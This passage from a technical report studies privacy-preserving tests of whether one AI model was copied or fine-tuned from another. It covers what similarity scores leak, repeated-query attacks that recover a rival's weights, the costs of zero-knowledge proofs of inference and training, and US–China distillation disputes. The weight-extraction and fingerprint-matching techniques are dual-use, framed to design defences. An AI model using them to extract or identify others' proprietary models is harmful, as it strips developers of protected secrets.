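| Chinese-LLaMA | Long further training on Chinese text | 93.57 | 90 | Yes |
| Guanaco | Fine-tuning on nearly 600,000 multilingual examples | 92.62 | 90 | Yes |
| BiLLa | Further training in a new language | 82.56 | 80 | Yes |
| Llama-2-7B | None (trained independently) | 3.16 | 0 | No |

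A learns almost nothing about B's model from a "no", but from a "yes" it learns that its own weights are close to B's. Suppose a "yes" requires a cosine of at least 0.9 between the two lists of weights. After scaling to length one, the lists are then at most √(2 − 2 × 0.9), or about 0.45, apart, and a model and its fine-tune are usually much closer. A therefore knows that its own model is an approximate copy of B's, which could help it find prompts that break B's product. Few people will object to this disclosure if B copied A's model. But if both companies started from the same open-weight model, an honest B has revealed to a competitor which one it used.

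An exact score also shows roughly how much further training B did. If the training added a change at right angles to the original weights and *r* times as long, a rival who knows the cosine *c* can compute

*r* = √(1/*c*² − 1).

The raw weights of Alpaca have a cosine similarity of 0.9991 with those of LLaMA-7B, and the weights of Chinese-Alpaca have a similarity of 0.9952. This suggests that training moved the weights by about 4% of their length in Alpaca and 10% in Chinese-Alpaca. The distance is only a rough guide to the amount of training. For example, Guanaco scores lower than Chinese-LLaMA in the table, although Guanaco's developers only fine-tuned it.

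Exact scores for several pairs of models can reveal the models' family tree. Chinese-Alpaca's invariants score 91.35 with LLaMA-7B but 97.44 with Chinese-LLaMA, so the two Chinese models probably share some training that came after LLaMA-7B. Yes-or-no answers would show only that all three are related.

Even a low score, if reported exactly, may reveal something about how B was trained. *HuRef* trained four small models with the same recipe but different seeds, and they scored between 2.1 and 2.4 with each other, compared with an average of 0.38 for independent models. A score of 2.2 might therefore suggest that B was trained with A's recipe, but the evidence is weak because Pythia-6.9B and RedPajama-7B, which come from different developers, also scored 2.4. Rounding scores to the nearest ten would remove this evidence, since all of these scores would become zero.

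Scores for every layer reveal how B modified the model. If B fine-tuned only the last eight of 32 blocks, the first 24 would each score exactly 1. Zhu and colleagues matched Llama 3.2-3B with Llama 3.1-8B block by block and could see which four blocks Meta had presumably removed. A developer might regard that choice as a trade secret.

Some protocols reveal details of the architecture before they produce any result. To compare two full lists of weights, both sides must know how long the lists are. A spectral signature has a fixed number of entries per block, so its length reveals the number of blocks. The invariants avoid this because their tables are the same size for every model.

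What the result reveals also depends on the score used. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* compares models' refusal vectors. Versions with rounded weights had cosines of 0.97 to 0.99 with their base models, merged models had 0.67 to 0.79, and models whose safety training somebody had broken had about 0.5. The paper presents this drop as a forensic sign of tampering, so a score meant to show descent could also suggest that someone removed B's safeguards. That suggestion might be false, because a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on another model's answers scored 0.57 with a rounded version of the original Llama.

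### Asking many times

One score reveals little about any single weight, but A can learn far more if it can repeat the test with inputs of its choice. Suppose B's weights are (4, 3) and the protocol returns an exact cosine for any vector A enters. A enters (1, 0) and gets 0.8, then enters (0, 1) and gets 0.6. A now knows B's weights except for a common factor, which it can find by trying values until the model works.

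The same attack works on a list of any length. Let *e*ᵢ be the unit vector with a 1 in position *i* and zeros elsewhere. Then

cos(*e*ᵢ, *b*) = *b*ᵢ/|*b*|,

so each run returns one of B's normalised weights.

Copying a model with 7 billion weights one weight at a time would take 7 billion runs. A could use fewer runs by packing several weights into each one, but *q* runs with *m* possible results each can distinguish at most *m*^*q* cases. If every weight has 16 bits and every result has 64, A needs at least 1.75 billion runs. Nobody is likely to copy a whole model this way, but A could read a few thousand numbers of its choice in a few thousand runs.

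If the test reports only whether the cosine reaches 0.9, the attack reveals almost nothing. A unit vector gets a "yes" only if a single weight accounts for 90% of the length of B's list. In a model with 7 billion weights, a typical weight accounts for about 0.001%, so almost every query returns "no". Each run gives A at most one bit, whatever A enters, so copying the model would take at least 112 billion runs.

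Even a one-bit result can be valuable. If A wants to identify the open-weight model that B started from, A can enter a hundred candidates, one after another, until the result is "yes".

A can also recover an exact score from yes-or-no answers. It blends its vector *a* with a random vector so that the blend has a cosine of *c* with *a*. The random part is almost perpendicular to B's weights, so a true score of *S* becomes *cS*, and the protocol returns "yes" only if *S* is at least 0.9/*c*. By trying different values of *c*, A can narrow down any score above 0.9, halving the remaining range with each run.

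These attacks mostly stop working if each side may use only one committed input. A commits to one file and proves in every run that its numbers come from that file. A then can't switch to unit vectors or blends, or try a hundred candidates, and repeating the run with the same two files returns the result A already has. If A must also show that the file gives the same answers as its product, it can't commit to a unit vector.

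Two smaller leaks remain. Several companies could each test their own model against B's and pool the results. B also needs a new commitment for each version it releases, so a series of exact scores would show how far each version has moved from A's model.

### Fingerprints that anyone can compare

If B publishes a fingerprint, B can't control how many comparisons are made with it. *HuRef* withholds the invariants because they could reveal the size, statistics and distribution of the weights. The table *XQK*ᵀ*X*ᵀ can reveal size because its rank can't exceed the number of coordinates in the model's embeddings, even though it always has 4,096 rows and columns. If the embeddings have 2,048 coordinates, anyone can compute the published table's rank and see that it is at most 2,048.

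The owner instead publishes the dog picture, which depends on only 512 numbers, far too few to reconstruct the invariants. But similar models produce similar pictures, and the program that makes them is public, so anyone can make a picture for every open-weight model and look for the one that resembles B's.

The images for LLaMA-7B and its descendants all show nearly the same Croatian sheepdog, with similar poses, coats and backgrounds. If B publishes such an image, anyone can see which family its model belongs to, even if B never agreed to a comparison with LLaMA. B can't take the image back, so people can also compare it with models released or leaked years later. Someone who buys a stolen model file could use the image to check that it is B's model or a close relative.

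A zero-knowledge proof can't hide what the picture shows, so the claim in the paper's conclusion that the process leaks no information to the public is too strong.

The string of bits in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* allows the same unwanted comparisons. An outsider can also use the bits to partly reconstruct the refusal vector behind them, by reversing the public random directions whose bit is 0 and then adding all the directions together. With 512 bits and a vector of 4,096 numbers, the sum has a cosine of about 0.27 with the real vector, compared with about 0.02 for a random guess. Each fingerprint also comes with a record that includes the length of the vector and the number of layers. An owner who published this record would disclose much of the model's architecture.

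### What a short sketch gives away

A sketch is a more general fingerprint. It consists of *k* sums of all the weights with public random plus and minus signs, like the projections in the norm proof. If A uses the same signs, the cosine between the two lists of sums is close to the cosine between the models, with a typical error of at most about 1/√*k*. With *k* = 10,000, the error is about 0.01, which is small enough to tell a fine-tune from an independent model. (To detect a disguised copy, the owners would have to sketch the invariants instead of the weights.)

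In general, a sketch doesn't reveal the weights, since 10,000 sums give only 10,000 equations for 7 billion unknowns. But if B fine-tuned a public model, an outsider can compute the public model's sketch and subtract it from B's, which leaves a sketch of the change. The length of that sketch, divided by √*k*, gives the size of the change to within about 1%.

If B changed only a few weights, the outsider can recover the changes. Standard methods need roughly 2*s* ln(*n*/*s*) sums to find *s* changed weights among *n*. For 200 changed weights among 7 billion, that is about 7,000 sums, fewer than B published. An ordinary fine-tune is safe from this because it changes far more weights. Even a rank-8 update to one large matrix has about 65,000 free numbers.

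A and B could keep the random signs to themselves and exchange sketches privately. Strangers then couldn't use the sketches, but A still could, because it knows the signs.

### When an estimate reveals more than the exact answer

An approximate score can reveal more about the secret inputs than an exact one, as *Secure Multiparty Computation of Approximations* (Feigenbaum, Ishai and colleagues, 2006) showed. In its example, a program computes the correct whole number, then sets the last bit to show whether the first party's input is even or odd. The result is off by at most one, so it is a good approximation, but it reveals something about the input that the exact answer does not. In a comparison of models, the last digit of an estimated score could similarly depend on the sign of B's first weight.

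An approximate result can reveal more about the inputs than the exact answer does. Functional privacy rules this out by requiring that someone who knows only the exact answer be able to generate random results indistinguishable from those of the approximation. The approximation therefore can't reveal anything about the inputs that the exact answer doesn't.

Exchanging sketches fails this test. Suppose A's list contains only zeros and B's contains a single 1, in position 700. The exact distance between the lists is 1, and A can't work out from that where B's 1 is. But B's sketch consists of position 700's signs in the *k* sums. A has the complete table of signs, so it can look up which position they belong to.

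A and B could keep the sketches inside a joint computation and release only the estimated score. This reduces the leak but doesn't generally eliminate it, because the error in the estimate still depends on signs that A knows.

One better protocol, designed by Feigenbaum and colleagues, estimates in how many positions two strings of *n* bits differ, using roughly √*n* bits of communication. If the strings differ in many positions, it compares randomly chosen positions without letting either side learn which ones; if they differ in few, it counts the differences exactly. Another, described in *Private Approximate Heavy Hitters*, estimates the length of the sum of two parties' vectors and reveals no more than the exact length would. If B reverses the signs of its numbers, the sum becomes the difference between A's and B's vectors. For vectors of length one, the squared length of that difference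 is 2 − 2*S*, so the protocol can also estimate the cosine *S*.

Even if A and B compute the inner product in full instead of estimating it, the result isn't exact, because computers round. Feigenbaum and colleagues give the example of two parties who add the logarithms of their numbers. The inputs (1, 10) and (2, 5) should both give 1, but rounding often makes the second result slightly different, so the last digits reveal which pair was used. In the joint protocol, A and B round every entry of their vectors before they start, so the last digits of their score depend on B's rounding errors too.

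Rounding the final score doesn't reliably fix this. If two models that B might have share a true score of 0.5, but the computer gives 0.4999 for one and 0.5001 for the other, rounding down to two decimals gives 0.49 and 0.50. Adding random noise works better. If rounding errors never exceed 10⁻⁸ and the protocol adds a random number between −0.001 and 0.001, the results for the two models have almost the same distribution, and an observer could tell them apart with an advantage of at most about 1 in 100,000.

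This noise protects only information that the exact score wouldn't reveal. If the exact score reveals too much, A and B have to agree on a less informative result.

### Thresholds, rounding and limits on runs

The *m*^*q* limit gives a simple way to compare results. One run with *m* possible results gives at most log₂ *m* bits:

- 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer
- about 4.4 bits for a cosine rounded to the nearest tenth, which has 21 possible values
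- about 7.7 bits for a cosine rounded to the nearest hundredth
- up to 64 bits for a score that the computer stores in 64 bits

With 32 layers, an exact score for each could give A up to 2,048 bits. A learns less when it can predict the answer. If A thinks there is a 1% chance of a "yes", it learns 0.08 bits on average from the test.

A and B have to fix the threshold before the first run so that a yes-or-no answer reveals only one bit. If A could rerun the test with a different threshold each time, seven runs would locate a score between 0 and 1 to within 1/128, even if both sides always used the same committed files.

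*Privacy Preserving Distance Computation using Somewhat-trusted Third Parties* (2016) offers a compromise in which the parties get an estimate of the distance only if it is below an agreed limit. For A and B, the parties would see the score only if it passed the threshold. An independent B would then reveal no more than it would with a yes-or-no answer, but if B failed the test, a court would see how strong the evidence against it is.

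### Adding noise

Differential privacy protects the details of an input by making the result partly random. It requires that, for any two neighbouring inputs, the probability of any result differs by at most a factor of *e*^ε. A small ε therefore means strong protection. The usual method is to publish *S* + *x*, where *x* is random noise with the density

*e*^(−|*x*|/λ)/(2λ), with λ = Δ/ε.

The sensitivity Δ is the most that the score can change when a neighbouring input replaces the real one.

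A and B first have to decide which inputs count as neighbours. If any two models counted, replacing one with another could change the cosine from −1 to 1, so Δ would be 2. With ε = 1, the typical noise would be larger than any possible score, making the result useless. This is unavoidable, because a result that reveals nothing about B's model can't show whether it descends from A's.

The noise can still protect smaller details. Suppose two vectors count as neighbours if they differ by at most a twentieth of their length. Then Δ is about 0.05, and with ε = 1, so is λ. A can still recognise a fine-tune, but the result gives only weak evidence of whether B trained it slightly more or less.

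Noise also causes wrong answers near the threshold *T*. If the true score is a distance *d* from *T*, the noise reverses the answer with probability ½*e*^(−*d*/λ). The table applies this formula to scores from *HuRef*, where scores go up to 100, with *T* = 60 and λ = 5.

| Models | True score | Correct side of 60 | Chance that noise reverses the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B | 3.2 | Below | 0.0006% |
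| OPT-6.7B and OPT-30B | 46.3 | Below | 3.2% |
| Chinese-Alpaca and BiLLa | 75.6 | Above | 2.2% |
| LLaMA-7B and BiLLa | 82.6 | Above | 0.5% |
| LLaMA-7B and Alpaca | 99.95 | Above | 0.02% |

A pair with a true score of exactly 60 would get a random answer. An error rate of 2% or 3% is hard to defend in court, especially when the parties added the error on purpose.

Fresh noise in every run would also average out. After 100 runs, the average noise would be a tenth as large as in one run, and the guarantee would weaken from ε to 100ε. The protocol should therefore record its first answer and repeat it if anyone asks again. Neither company may choose the noise alone, since B could pick a large negative number and pass. Instead, each can commit to a random number, and the protocol can generate the noise from their sum.

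*Distributed Private Data Analysis* (2011) favours choosing together what to compute and how to compute it. One of its protocols uses a coarser approximation to reduce communication. One party sees intermediate sums that are not part of the output, but the whole protocol remains differentially private. A and B could similarly save work by computing their score less precisely, since they are going to blur it anyway.

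Two companies that compare one pair of files once probably don't need to add noise to the result. A yes-or-no answer with a fixed threshold already reveals very little and, unlike noise, doesn't introduce random errors. Noise makes more sense for a service that publishes scores for many models.

### Refusing the test

B can avoid all of these leaks by refusing the test, but a refusal also reveals information. Suppose 10 of 100 accused companies copied a model. Nine of these 10 refuse the test, and so do 18 of the 90 innocent companies, which want to protect their secrets. A third of the companies that refuse are then guilty, so a refusal raises the probability of guilt from 10% to 33%.

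Better privacy makes a refusal more suspicious, because innocent companies have less reason to refuse. If only 2% of them refused, the probability of guilt after a refusal would be 83%. An innocent company with a good reason to refuse, such as a contract that forbids using a customer's model in any outside test, would then look guilty.

A licence can solve this problem by requiring every licensee to take the test with each release. Taking part then implies no suspicion, and refusing for any reason breaches the contract. Routine tests also hide whom A suspects. If A asks only B to take a test, B learns that A suspects it and, if guilty, has time to prepare a decoy before the test begins.

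## What would it cost for the largest models?

A licence can require a test with every release only if companies can afford to run it. The cost depends on whether the test has to compare two sets of stored weights, prove that a model gave certain answers, or prove how its developer trained it.

Suppose A's and B's models each have a trillion weights. That is about the size of Kimi K2, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model that, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, uses only about 32 billion of its weights for each token. The largest model in the experiments below has 400 billion weights, so every figure for a trillion weights is calculated rather than measured. Unless the text says otherwise, the calculation assumes that a measurement from a smaller model grows in proportion to the number of weights, an assumption that may not hold in practice.

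### Comparing stored weights

Shang and colleagues' norm proof, which shows that B's weights are within a set distance of A's, took 78.5 seconds for an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix. A trillion weights fill about 14,900 such matrices, so if time scales with the number of matrices, the norm proof would take 13.5 days on one workstation. The rank proof would take 20 days and the sparse proof 34 days. Each matrix can be proved separately, so 1,000 workstations would finish the norm proof in about 20 minutes.

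These figures could be too high or too low. A real system would have to carry out cryptography that the prototype only simulates, which would add time, but the prototype is also an unoptimised Python program and could run faster. The norm proof also needs more than its current 40 random projections to be safe. Most of the proof's time goes into these projections, so a repaired version with 200 would take about 68 days.

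For a model with a trillion weights, a specialised proof of a cosine would more likely take hours than years. Liang and colleagues took 4 to 6 seconds on one GPU to prove all the matrix products that involve the weights of a model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. At that speed, a trillion weights would take 45 to 90 minutes. A cosine is a different calculation, but it also uses every weight. The general-purpose proof system that Shang and colleagues used for comparison is much slower, because it handles large sums of products less efficiently than newer proofs do. It took 11 hours for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so a trillion weights would take 75 years on one machine.

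B also has to commit to its weights in a form that the proof system can use. Liang and colleagues needed 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights. At that rate, a trillion weights would take 34 to 39 hours on one GPU. B makes this commitment once per release and can reuse it in every later proof.

### Comparing weights jointly

In the joint protocol, each side sends an 8-byte masked number for every number in its vector. The table shows the result for a trillion-weight model with 100 blocks, assuming both sides send at once over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

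| What each side enters | Numbers | Data each side sends (arithmetic) | Time (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1 trillion | 8 TB | 1.8 hours |
| The weights of two blocks | 20 billion | 160 GB | 2 minutes |
| The three invariants | 100 million | 0.8 GB | 0.6 seconds |
| A sketch of 10,000 sums | 10,000 | 80 KB | Under a millisecond |

Protection against cheating would increase the traffic. In the robustness test by Song and colleagues, authenticated shares multiplied it by 8.6. If the same factor applied here, each side would have to send 69 TB to compare all the weights, and the comparison would take about 15 hours, which is still feasible for two large companies.

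Comparing only two blocks saves a lot, but the parties should pick the blocks at random after both have committed. Otherwise B could evade the test by replacing only those two blocks of a stolen model. Using the invariants takes even less traffic.

A sketch makes the traffic negligible, but each owner must then prove that its sums came from its committed weights. The norm proof includes this step for 40 sums, so proving a 40-sum sketch would also take roughly 13.5 days. When the true cosine is near zero, an estimate from 40 sums is typically off by about 0.16. With a threshold of 0.6, an independent model would be flagged less than once in 10,000 tests, while an undisguised fine-tune would almost certainly exceed the threshold. A 10,000-sum sketch would be more precise, but proving it this way would take 250 times as long, or about nine years on one workstation.

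The parties must draw the random signs after both have committed. If B knew the signs for a 40-sum sketch beforehand, it could change its weights by less than 0.001% of their length and make its sums look like those of an unrelated model.

### Proving the model's answers

To show that the committed file is the model B's customers use, B has to prove forward passes, in which the model processes a text from the first block to the last. The usual reference point is zkLLM, a system from 2024 that took up to 15 minutes to prove one forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still called it the fastest existing system, but two systems from November 2026 are much faster.

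In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a forward pass of a 32-billion-weight model on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, using one GPU. Per weight and token, that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents per request. However, the proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. *Sable* therefore suits open models, or disputes in which the verifier is allowed to see the weights.

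The other system, FlashProve, does hide the weights. Anthropic developed it with outside researchers and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, of which about 16 billion process each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve averages about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens, but it works on 24 requests at a time, so a single proof takes longer.

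A court official who wants to check that B's file matches its service might ask for proofs of 1,000 queries. The times below are calculated from the published speeds.

| System | Model | Text per query | 1,000 queries on one GPU (arithmetic) | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | One forward pass | Up to 10 days | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues | 13 billion weights | 512 tokens | 36 hours | Yes, by design |
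| *Sable*, by Solberg | 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens | 26 hours | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion weights, 16 billion per token | 1,024 tokens | 2.6 hours | Yes |

Checking FlashProve's proofs would take longer than producing them. Each takes about 17 seconds to verify on an ordinary processor with 24 threads, so verifying 1,000 would take about 4.7 hours. Those 1,000 proofs would take up about 19 gigabytes.

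Kimi K2 uses twice as many weights per token as Llama 4 Maverick, so by our arithmetic, proving 1,000 queries for a model like it would take about five hours on one GPU. If the model used all trillion weights for every token instead of being a mixture of experts, the proofs would take almost a week. FlashProve's commitment took 39 minutes for Llama 4 Maverick, which scales to about 1.6 hours for a trillion weights. Memory may be a bigger problem than time. The prover needed about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory on top of the GPU's own, and a trillion weights could need over 700.

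One commitment in FlashProve covers about 16 million requests, after which B has to make a new one to keep its weights hidden. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without this limit, in which every proof hides its values with fresh random numbers. Its prover also skips any expert that a text doesn't use, so proving time would depend on the weights the text uses instead of the model's total size.

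FlashProve's developers reported its speeds themselves. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) offers some independent evidence that such figures can be roughly reproduced. It reran another published prover on a model with 0.27 billion weights and reached 57 tokens per minute, 89% of the speed originally reported.

### The price of exact arithmetic

FlashProve and *Sable* both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg reports that this version picks a different token from the ordinary model 13.7% of the time in *Sable*, and 6.8% or 9.4% of the time in FlashProve, depending on the text.

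These differences matter when an official wants to check answers that B's customers already received. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. An official comparing tokens would therefore have to accept a mismatch rate of perhaps 10% from an honest company, which would make it easier for a dishonest one to pass with a decoy. B could avoid this problem by serving customers the whole-number version, with some loss of accuracy.

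FlashProve is also limited to texts of 1,024 tokens and to mixture-of-experts models. It hides the weights but not the architecture.

B can save most of the work by proving only part of each forward pass. The sampling method that Anchuri and colleagues tested on Llama-2-7B cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but its guarantee is weaker. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends proving only sampled layers to a model with 70 billion weights, but that result comes from a single run.

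### An estimate for the missing proof

These speeds also help estimate how long it would take to prove that B's invariants were computed from its committed weights, a proof the joint protocol lacks. Computing the invariants takes about as much computation as running 4,096 tokens through two blocks.

In a trillion-weight model with 100 blocks, two blocks contain 20 billion weights. *Sable* handled 32 billion weights and 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds. Scaling that time down to 20 billion weights suggests the proof might take about a minute on one GPU. Making the proof zero-knowledge shouldn't change the time much, since Solberg found that FlashProve takes about as long per token per weight used as *Sable* does on ordinary models.

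The estimate could be off by a large factor. For example, the invariants may need more precise numbers than the 8-bit ones that *Sable* uses in its matrix products. Someone would also have to decide how to apply the feed-forward invariant to a mixture-of-experts block. But even if the proof took 100 times as long, it would finish in under two hours.

### Proving fine-tuning

Proving training takes far more work, because every step adds a backward pass and an update of the weights to the forward pass.

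*VeriLoRA*, by Liao, Wang and colleagues, proved single steps of LoRA fine-tuning. For a model with 13 billion weights, one step on one training example took 249 seconds to prove on an A100 GPU, and committing to the weights took another 554 seconds. The paper describes its proofs as about 1,000 times slower than ordinary fine-tuning, but its timings suggest a smaller gap. For a model with 3 billion weights, a step took 0.89 seconds without a proof and 122 seconds to prove, or 137 times as long.

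Suppose B fine-tunes the 13-billion-weight model for 1,000 steps of 16 examples each. The proof would take 46 days on one GPU, or almost ten years for a trillion-weight model if proving time grows in proportion to model size (arithmetic). The second figure may be too high, because proving time only doubled between the 3-billion-weight model and the 13-billion-weight one. B could also spread the work over many GPUs. A company that wanted to prove its model was a licensed fine-tune could perhaps afford this, but the rank proof would give it similar evidence for much less.

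Liang and colleagues estimate that their proof, which covers the finished model's predictions but not its training, would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights would take 2.8 hours. But their time estimates grew only 8.3-fold when the number of weights grew 104-fold, and if that trend continued, the proof would take about 16 minutes.

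### The dispute over full training

Estimates of the cost of proving a complete training run differ enormously. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an estimate by Baker and colleagues that a proof would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. At that rate, a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues themselves expect an overhead of less than 10%.

Most of this difference comes from what they count. The higher estimate is for proving the whole computation. The lower one is for spot checks of a few calculations, and it includes only the extra work during training, not the cost of producing the proofs:

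| Extra work | Estimated share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making every calculation repeatable | 1.6% to 8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate numbers | 0.5% to 1.5% | Assumes a faster program than the one tested |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps | Under 0.1% | Calculated for a 405-billion-weight model |

The hashing program that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested added between 1.6% and 3.3%. If that range replaces the expected figure, the total could reach 11.5%. The first row also assumes that a result from eight GPUs holds for the 16,384 that trained Llama 3.1 405B.

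Storage could also cost more than the table shows. One copy of a trillion weights takes 2 TB, so storing the last 100 steps would take 200 TB. If the auditor can pick any step of a million-step run, the developer would have to keep 2 million TB, or store occasional copies and repeat the training from the nearest earlier one.

The estimate of 500,000 may also be out of date. According to Help Net Security, FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software to process the same text. If someone could prove complete training at a similar ratio, proving a $100 million run would cost about $8 billion. Nobody has shown that this is possible, because FlashProve doesn't cover the backward pass, and whole-number arithmetic may work less well for training than for answering. Even so, almost no developer would pay 80 times the cost of training to prove where a model came from. Spot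 checks therefore look like the only affordable way to verify a full run, although they would miss some violations.

Even spot checks wouldn't yet work for Kimi K2, because the design excludes mixture-of-experts models. It also excludes reinforcement learning, a growing part of training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list both among thirteen open problems, and they estimate 36 months for a first version that supports neither.

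### How far each method has got

| Method | Largest size demonstrated | Measured cost | Obstacle to the next size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of a limited update, by Shang and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 6.2 minutes on one processor core | Part of the cryptography is simulated, and the norm proof needs repair |
| Joint comparison of hidden weights, by Edemacu and colleagues | A small classifier of handwritten digits | 8.3 seconds for the slowest party | It encrypts every weight separately and leaks the initiator's weights |
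| Proof of a forward pass, weights visible, by Solberg | 32 billion weights, 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds on one GPU | Proofs gradually reveal the weights |
| Proof of a forward pass, weights hidden (FlashProve) | 400 billion weights, 1,024 tokens | 110 tokens per second on one GPU | Memory, and the limit on text length |
| Proof of an evaluation, by Liang and colleagues | 13 billion weights, on synthetic numbers | 131 seconds, added up from separate operations | Nobody has timed a complete proof on a real model |
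| Proof of LoRA fine-tuning, by Liao and colleagues | 13 billion weights | 249 seconds per step with one example | The cost recurs for every step and example |
| Proof of full training steps (Kaizen) | 10 million weights | 15 minutes per step | Every step needs a proof of a backward pass through the whole model |
| Spot checks of full training, by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | None | None for the complete system | Nobody has proved a backward pass in the GPU's own arithmetic at scale |

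## Could rival states settle a dispute this way?

Now suppose A and B are rival governments instead of companies. A's intelligence service believes that B's army is running a copy of a model that one of A's laboratories trained and never released, and B denies it. The comparison uses the same arithmetic as before, but no judge can order B to take part.

### What changes when the parties are states

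A court can make a company hand over a file, appoint an examiner, and count a sudden disconnection against the party that caused it, but the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. B will therefore take the test only if it expects to lose more by refusing than by taking it.

Each side also distrusts the other's hardware. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which make the sealed hardware described earlier, are all American. If the United States accused China, China would have to send its weights to a chip certified by a company subject to US law. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years to reach regulators. An openly designed chip would avoid dependence on one company, but they expect it to take even longer because states would first have to agree on the design.

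The accused model may be a state secret, so state B may not want to admit that it exists, even if B is innocent. As with companies, a finding that the model descends from state A's model would help A find its weaknesses.

A also has secrets to protect. If A names the model it lost, it tells every other government which model it values and that its security failed, and perhaps hints at how it found out. A may prefer to say nothing, because a thief who feels safe will keep using a model that A knows well. Cryptography can hide some of this information. If A has published commitments to 100 models, it can prove in zero knowledge that the file it enters is one of them without revealing which. This hides the model from onlookers and from an innocent B, but not from a guilty B, which already knows what it stole.

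### What the United States and China have accused each other of

The public accusations so far concern distillation, which a comparison of weights is not designed to detect. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. It repeated the accusation in a letter to a US congressional committee on 12 February 2026. In the letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said that Chinese firms used "third-party routers" to get around access restrictions and had moved on to pipelines that combine synthetic data with large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences.

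Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days later, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The US government then made the same charge. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that entities based mainly in China were running "industrial-scale" campaigns through tens of thousands of surrogate accounts. The Chinese embassy replied that it opposed "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies and that China valued intellectual property (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*).

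In September, the American security agencies NSA, FBI and CISA published a joint advisory that lists six Chinese companies and the American models each one targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

China's commerce ministry called these accusations "groundless" and a pretext for an industrial monopoly. The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* also reports that in July Beijing had accused American AI developers of using Chinese examples to train their models.

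| Accusation | Test that could address it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Three Chinese laboratories trained on Claude's answers (Anthropic) | A private comparison of Anthropic's logs with the laboratories' training data | The laboratories could leave the answers out or paraphrase them |
| DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs (Computer Weekly) | The same comparison with OpenAI's logs | Data cleaning and synthetic data leave few exact matches |
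| Distillation is the core of six companies' strategy (CyberScoop) | A proof of training on committed data, with a count of matching examples | Proving a full training run costs far too much |
| American developers trained on Chinese examples (The Straits Times) | A private comparison of the Chinese examples with American training data | American developers would have to submit their own data |

Watermarks can't settle the February accusation, because Anthropic only began watermarking text from new Claude models in August. They could help with later accusations. A government that demands a check of training data should expect the same demand in return. American developers may not welcome that demand because, as Computer Weekly points out, others accuse them of training on data without permission.

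If the Americans suspected copied weights, they could check much more easily. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models, so OpenAI or Anthropic could run the robust test on its own machines without asking anyone. The company could then prove the result in zero knowledge, but to be believed, it would need to have cryptographically committed to its own weights before the Chinese release.

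No government appears to have publicly accused another of stealing a leading model's weights. The nearest well-known case involves two Chinese companies. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared statistics of the models' published weights and claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Huawei denied it. Because both models were open, comparing them didn't require keeping the weights secret.

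### Comparing warheads without seeing inside them

Arms control researchers have worked for decades on a similar problem with two secret objects. A treaty limiting nuclear warheads might require a state to dismantle some of its own. That state, called the host, brings a closed container and declares that there is a warhead inside. The other side's inspector has to confirm this without learning the warhead's design.

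A warhead inspector can check a few attributes of an object, such as whether it contains more than an agreed mass of plutonium, or compare it with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The template comparison serves the same purpose as a similarity score between two models.

Ordinary radiation measurements would reveal too much, because they depend on the warhead's shape and materials. Engineers therefore developed information barriers, devices that process the measurement internally and show only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this approach from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a barrier together.

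The host worries that such a device might store the secret readings, and the inspector worries that it might show green whatever it measures. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser tried to address both concerns in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019) by building a device around the 6502, a processor from 1975. The processor has only a few thousand transistors, and its designers are very unlikely to have planned a backdoor for a warhead inspection decades later.

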